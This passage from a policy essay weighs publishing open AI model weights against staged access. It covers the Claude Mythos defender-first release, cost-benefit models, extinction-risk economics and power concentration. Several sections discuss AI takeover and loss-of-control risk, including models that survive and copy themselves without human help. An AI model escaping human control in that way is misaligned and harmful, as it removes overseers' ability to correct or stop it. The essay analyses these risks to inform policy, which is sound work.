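A warning is useful only if somebody can act on it. The US government was able to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's latest model in June 2026 because both were still on the companies' servers. Lawfare reports that officials lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. A ban on open weights after a first attack would stop new releases but leave every existing copy in place.

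Those copies might include models much more capable than the one the attacker used. If an attack takes a year to prepare and AI's contribution doubles every four months, as in the earlier illustration, the newest published model would be eight times as helpful as the attacker's by the time anyone saw the result. In the ten-year example, a developer that has published its weights and learns after a year that the severe model is right faces nine more years of net losses, or about $165 billion. Better defences would reduce that figure, and governments could restrict other things an attacker needs, such as synthetic genetic material, but these measures have to work against people who already have the model.

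Governments may also respond slowly. *Radical Optionality* argues that the institutions to govern very powerful AI will take years to build, so society must start building them before the dangerous capabilities exist. This weakens Alexander's case less than it seems to, because a panicked government can ban something without much expertise. The delay matters more for responses that need expertise, such as deciding which models to restrict or finding out whether a disease outbreak was deliberate.

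### The staged release of Claude Mythos

Staged access gives a model to selected defenders first, so that they can prepare while the developer can still change its mind. In 2019, for example, OpenAI published the largest version of its GPT-2 model 264 days after announcing it, according to Commey. Moonshot's gap with Kimi K3 was eleven days, which gave outsiders little time to learn anything.

Anthropic used staged access for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. It said the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that others would soon have similar capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the company considered the model too dangerous for general release and wanted to give defenders time. Twelve launch partners (including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google and Microsoft) and more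 than 40 other organisations could use the model, but only for defensive work.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, counted more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. The bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, disclosing and patching them. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries and said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them. A week later, nine weeks after the announcement, the public got Fable 5, a restricted version that, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, has the same base model with safeguards around its riskiest functions.

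*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) used public records of software vulnerabilities to measure the effect of the early access, comparing firms that had it with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch.

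That fall is weak evidence that the disclosures prevented attacks, because the number of exploited flaws didn't change. If defenders disclose more than twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the exploited share drops by more than half, even if attackers would never have found the extra flaws. The result is better evidence that the disclosures didn't help attackers, which had been a serious worry. Mosk also found that flaws were less likely to be under attack already when firms disclosed them, as we would expect if defenders were finding them before attackers did. But Anthropic chose the partners, the Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules, and the records don't show whether users installed the patches.

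Staged access also leaves some defenders out. The R Street Institute objects that banks, hospitals and utilities stay vulnerable longer if they must wait for the best tools, while attackers carry on. Mosk found that after the launch, independent researchers who had worked only on the partners' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. This partly answers the objection, since the excluded firms got more human help, though not necessarily enough to match Mythos.

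### How long a head start should last

*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs only one to break in. Exclusive access to the AI model gives the bank time to remove flaws before the attacker starts. Depending on the inputs, the best policy is to withhold the AI model, stage its release or release it immediately.

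The main drawback of a longer head start is that everyone else waits, so the head start should be shorter for a model that is more valuable to the public. If AI makes both sides better at searching, staged access becomes the best policy in more circumstances, but the head start needn't be longer. Gans derives these results for cases in which the bank has few flaws to begin with, so they may not apply to old software with many flaws.

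The illustrative release shows roughly when each policy is best. With a 10% weight on the severe model, each month of delay costs about $600 million in net benefits, ignoring what the selected defenders gain from early access. Expected harm over the ten years is $28.5 billion, so a month's head start is worthwhile if the preparation permanently cuts that harm by more than about 2%. Immediate release is better if even the first month falls short of that threshold. Otherwise, staging the release is better, with the delay ending when another month would lose more in benefits than it would prevent in harm. Withholding is best if expected harm would exceed the benefits even after all the preparation defenders could manage.

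A head start also has to be long enough for defenders to use it. If defenders finish deploying protection at an average rate μ and attackers obtain a substitute at an average rate λ_S, Commey shows that the chance of defenders finishing first, within a head start of length τ, is

[μ/(μ + λ_S)] × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

λ_S is a rate of acquisition and is unrelated to Weitzman's λ. In Commey's illustrative baseline, defenders take about five months on average and attackers take about a year. A one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time, and a nine-week head start succeeds about a third of the time. If defenders instead take two years on average and attackers take three months, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time, and extending it indefinitely barely helps. Commey cites a July 2026 estimate from the UK AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models were four to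 seven months behind closed ones in cyber tasks, which suggests that attackers may need less time than the baseline assumes.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, explain why defenders need the extra time. An attacker has to find a flaw and write a program to exploit it, while a defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. Attackers can also study the shipped patch to discover the flaw. Giving both sides the same model at once therefore leaves the defender behind, however good the model is. In their calculations, early access for defenders remains the best policy across a range of inputs. Their estimates of the models' abilities came from a panel of language models, however, so the range may not cover the real uncertainty. One case from the Mythos release fits their account well. Mozilla used the model to find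 and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before any public release.

All of this evidence concerns software, where a defender can remove a flaw permanently once someone finds it. Few biological vulnerabilities can be fixed this way. Developing a vaccine or stockpiling protective equipment can take longer than any head start a developer is likely to give defenders, who may not know which pathogen to prepare for. A few months of staged access would help much less against an engineered pandemic, probably the harm with the fattest tail, unless the developer also used the time to test the model and was prepared never to publish its weights.

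## Large stakes on the side of access

Never publishing a dangerous model's weights is the safest choice only if withholding them doesn't risk catastrophe too. In the illustrative release, publishing brings an ordinary financial benefit of $10 billion a year. Taleb and colleagues assume the same kind of asymmetry between harms and benefits when they argue that nobody can balance ruin against potential gains, which they call "necessarily finite". But some supporters of open models think withholding could itself contribute to a catastrophe, such as AI escaping human control or a few people using it to seize permanent power. If they are right, the benefits of publishing may have a fat tail as well as the harms.

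### Infinity on both sides

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the release adds a 0.1% yearly chance of a misuse disaster but helps prevent another kind of disaster, cutting its yearly chance by 0.1 percentage points. Both kinds kill at least 1,000 people, and their death tolls have a tail index of 0.5. Without a cap on the death toll, the expected harm and the expected benefit are both infinite, so their difference is undefined.

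Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, showed how badly this can go wrong with a bet they call the Pasadena game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the payoff alternates between gains and losses that grow with the number of tosses. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …. The terms add up to about 0.69 in that order, but reordering them can produce any total.

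One fix is to count both sides up to the same limit. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) uses an infinite number, ω, as the upper bound of every sum. At a tail index of 0.5, the average death toll is then roughly √(1,000ω). The two disasters in the example cancel, so the decision depends on the $10 billion. If one disaster has a fatter tail, it determines the decision, however small its probability.

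That rule can mislead because deaths cannot exceed the world's population of 8 billion. Suppose the release adds a 0.1% chance of a disaster with an index of 0.6 and removes a 0.01% chance of one with an index of 0.5. Under Ord's method, the removed danger is infinitely worse. With a cap of 8 billion deaths, however, the added danger costs $8.6 billion a year and the removed one $2.8 billion. The removed danger would be worse only if the cap exceeded about 580 trillion deaths. Ord acknowledges that such distributions are very sensitive to whether the upper limit is infinite or just extremely large.

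Other repairs work only if the decision does not change the probability of the extreme outcomes. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) shows that a decision-maker can then ignore infinite payoffs and compare the finite ones. Wilkinson's *The unexpected value of the future* examines a method that compares two options by matching their outcomes in order, worst with worst, median with median, and so on. The method can handle a choice that adds a fixed benefit to every outcome, but not one that makes a gamble with two fat tails more or less likely. A release that changes the odds of disaster is closer to the second kind of choice.

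Wilkinson also considers a utility function that flattens out for both very large gains and very large losses, which makes the expected value finite. Ordinary risk aversion flattens the gains but makes large losses count for more, which is how Weitzman got an infinite result.

Caps remove the infinities, but the analyst now needs two caps. The table uses the first example again, where both disasters have an index of 0.5 and a 0.1% chance, but excludes events above each cap.

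| Cap on deaths from misuse | Cap on deaths from the disaster that release helps prevent | Net result of release per year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 8 billion | gain of $10 billion |
| 8 billion | 1 billion | loss of $8.3 billion |
| 1 billion | 8 billion | gain of $28.3 billion |

The true limits could be lower than the world's population and needn't be equal. For example, biology might stop an engineered pandemic well short of killing everyone, while nothing comparable limits a hostile superintelligence.

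Weitzman saw the problem in climate policy. He asked how to compare the fat tail of climate change with the fat tails of proposed remedies, such as nuclear power, geoengineering and storing carbon in the ocean floor, and admitted that he didn't know. He advised finding out what each remedy costs, how much it thins the tail, and what bad side effects it has. To follow that advice, a supporter of release has to name the danger the model would reduce and explain how.

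### How much extinction risk growth could justify

The largest benefits people expect from AI are much faster economic growth and longer lives. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how much risk of human extinction these benefits would justify. The article is about developing AI at all, not releasing one model.

In the simpler of two models in the 2023 working paper, each year that society uses AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Society should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because ten is the ratio of the growth rate to the yearly risk. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about six years of consumption. If η is 1, that value rises so slowly with wealth that society should continue for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If η is 2, society should stop after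 four and a half years, when it would be 57% richer and would have accepted a 4% chance of extinction. At a yearly risk of 2%, it should never start, for either value of η.

The difference comes from a ceiling on utility. Jones writes the utility of a year of life as

u(c) = ū + c^(1−η) / (1 − η)

where death has a utility of zero and the constant ū makes life worth living. If η is above 1, the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so utility can never exceed ū. Take η = 2 and set today's consumption at 1. For a year of life to be worth six years of consumption, ū has to be 7. Utility today is then 6, and infinite wealth would raise it only to 7, which isn't worth more than a one-in-seven chance of death. An η of 1.01 also implies a ceiling, but at 106, which is too high to discourage many gambles.

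Jones's richer model includes the 2% growth that society would enjoy without AI. At η = 2, this halves the acceptable risk for infinite wealth to 7.1%. The next table gives the largest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting in that model. In the columns with longer lives, AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| η | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
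|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At an η of 2 or 3, living longer matters far more than getting richer, because each extra dollar in a given year adds less utility than the last, while an extra year of life adds a whole year's utility. Jones describes extinction risk and lower mortality as being "in the same units".

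Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate by about one and a half percentage points, the acceptable risk for infinite wealth at η = 2 falls to 3.1% if lives don't get longer and rises to 91% if they do. Few voters would accept the second figure. Jones admits that the calculation treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and many people disagree. The calculation also leaves out safety research and the option to wait. Houlden (2024), in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, adds ordinary growth to the simpler model and finds a shorter optimal period of AI use, in one case 15 years instead of 37. Houlden also warns against applying such numbers to real decisions.

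None of these percentages is an acceptable risk for a single release, because no one model will double life expectancy, and most of what AI does for growth or medicine doesn't depend on whether strangers can download the weights. But the distinction between money and lives still applies. If η is 2 or more, wealth alone can't give the benefits a tail that matches the tail of the harms, but lives saved can offset lives lost one for one. The illustrative release causes about 2,830 expected deaths a year under the severe model, so its $10 billion of benefits outweighs the harm only if a life is worth less than about $3.5 million. If the release instead saved 3,000 lives a year through better medicine, its benefits would outweigh the harm at any value of life, provided that scattered deaths are as bad as deaths in one disaster.

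### Publishing models to make later ones safer

Greenblatt thinks open models could save lives by reducing the risk that people lose control of later, much more powerful AI. He estimates 100,000 deaths a year from open models that help amateurs make biological weapons, but thinks the reduction in later risk probably outweighs them. With the weights, researchers outside AI companies can retrain a model however they like, study its internal workings and use versions that don't refuse requests. Open models also make the public more aware of what AI can do, which might help against other dangers, including a coup by people using AI.

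Greenblatt thinks the later risk is so large that a tiny reduction in it would offset the harm from open releases. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or 1.6 billion people. A year of open releases would therefore prevent as many expected deaths as it causes if it lowered that total by one part in 16,000.

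The same arithmetic works against Greenblatt if open models raise the later risk instead of lowering it. He concedes that they also help outsiders make AI more capable in general, which he considers probably bad. If open models raised the later risk by one part in 16,000 on balance, they would double the death toll instead of cancelling it. He doesn't try to justify the size of the net effect in detail, and we have no way to measure one this small. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* adds that open models carry a loss-of-control risk of their own, and that most proposed defences assume bad actors don't have the weights.

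Greenblatt doesn't campaign for release, because the deaths would be a serious harm, the benefit is uncertain, and he sees better uses for advocacy. He would regard publishing such a model as an aggressive, unilateral act unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly, had made the decision. But he also advises people worried about takeover not to campaign against these releases, and instead to press companies to keep their safety promises, test their models properly and remove dangerous virology from the training data, which he guesses might cut the risk by half or two-thirds.

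Greenblatt's judgement reverses for more capable models. He thinks open weights will probably be harmful once a model can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or can survive and copy itself without human help. He is less sure about models that significantly accelerate research into new biological weapons. He wrote this in 2025. By February 2026, it was already getting hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, which he thinks is somewhat higher than his own. Since open models trail closed ones by months, his case for tolerating release may not apply for much longer.

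### Power in few hands

Another argument for access is that closed AI concentrates power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers this the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The signatories of Microsoft's letter argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, because those models can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. They want to keep the frontier "plural". Alexander, who is neutral on open weights, describes the stakes as the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". He thinks there are other ways to stay free, but fewer and harder ones.

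The market is concentrated. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers account for about 88% of US companies' use of AI through paid connections to a provider's models. Its author works for Reflection, which signed the letter. The concentration is evidence of an ordinary monopoly problem, with high prices and weak bargaining power. The catastrophic version is a company or government that uses AI to make its power permanent. Under Taleb and colleagues' definition, harm that lasts forever is infinite, so permanent tyranny would count as ruin too. If withholding models made such tyranny more likely, the potential gains from release would no longer be "necessarily finite".

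It is much less clear whether open weights would prevent such a takeover. Anthropic argues that an authoritarian state could use powerful AI for military dominance or repression whether or not anyone published the weights, and that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for an army. A company that keeps its best model to itself could also use it this way, whatever others publish. Alexander points out that people with an open model can use it but can't improve on it as a frontier laboratory could. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) supports this point, although Mozilla campaigns for openness. None of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with the full recipe for its training data.

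Still, a model that trails the best by about four months, which is Mozilla's estimate of the gap, is a check on some abuses because critics and small countries can use it if a provider cuts them off. Anthropic's worldwide shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed that users can lose access overnight, and on a government's orders.

### What only downloadable weights can provide

The case for publishing weights depends on what they add to closed or limited access, not on everything the model can do.

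| Benefit | What closed or limited access could provide | What needs downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and medicine | Most of it, with vetted access for sensitive biology | Use without a connection or an outside provider |
| Safety research | Retraining and study of a model's internals, if the developer agrees | Research that the developer would refuse |
| Defence against attacks | Early access for chosen defenders | Tools for defenders whom the developer leaves out |
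| Secure supply | Contracts and legal guarantees | A copy that nobody can switch off |
| A check on concentrated power | Competing developers and outside inspection | Capable models in many independent hands |

Safety research is probably the easiest of these benefits to provide another way. Greenblatt says that better access for researchers would substantially reduce the benefits of open weights. Developers could offer that access now, though a company may be reluctant to help its harshest critics.

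Several benefits in the right-hand column don't require a frontier model. Mozilla describes East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run offline on a phone. It also describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that supplied them. Neither group needs a model that could help with a biological attack, though both need to own the model they use.

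Checking concentrated power is the difficult case, because weak models do little of it. Suppose, as with the earlier safeguards, that limited access provides $9 billion of the illustrative release's $10 billion in benefits and prevents nine in ten misuse events. With a 10% weight on the severe model, publishing the weights adds $1 billion in benefits and about $2.6 billion in expected harm, so limited access is better. But if permanent tyranny is as bad as losing 8 billion lives, publishing would be better if it lowered the yearly chance of tyranny by one in 50 million. Nobody can show that a release would lower the chance by that much, or that it wouldn't raise it by arming a would-be tyrant.

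A developer could keep part of that check by giving defenders a head start before publishing each model. This suits models whose main danger is hacking much better than models that can help someone start an epidemic.
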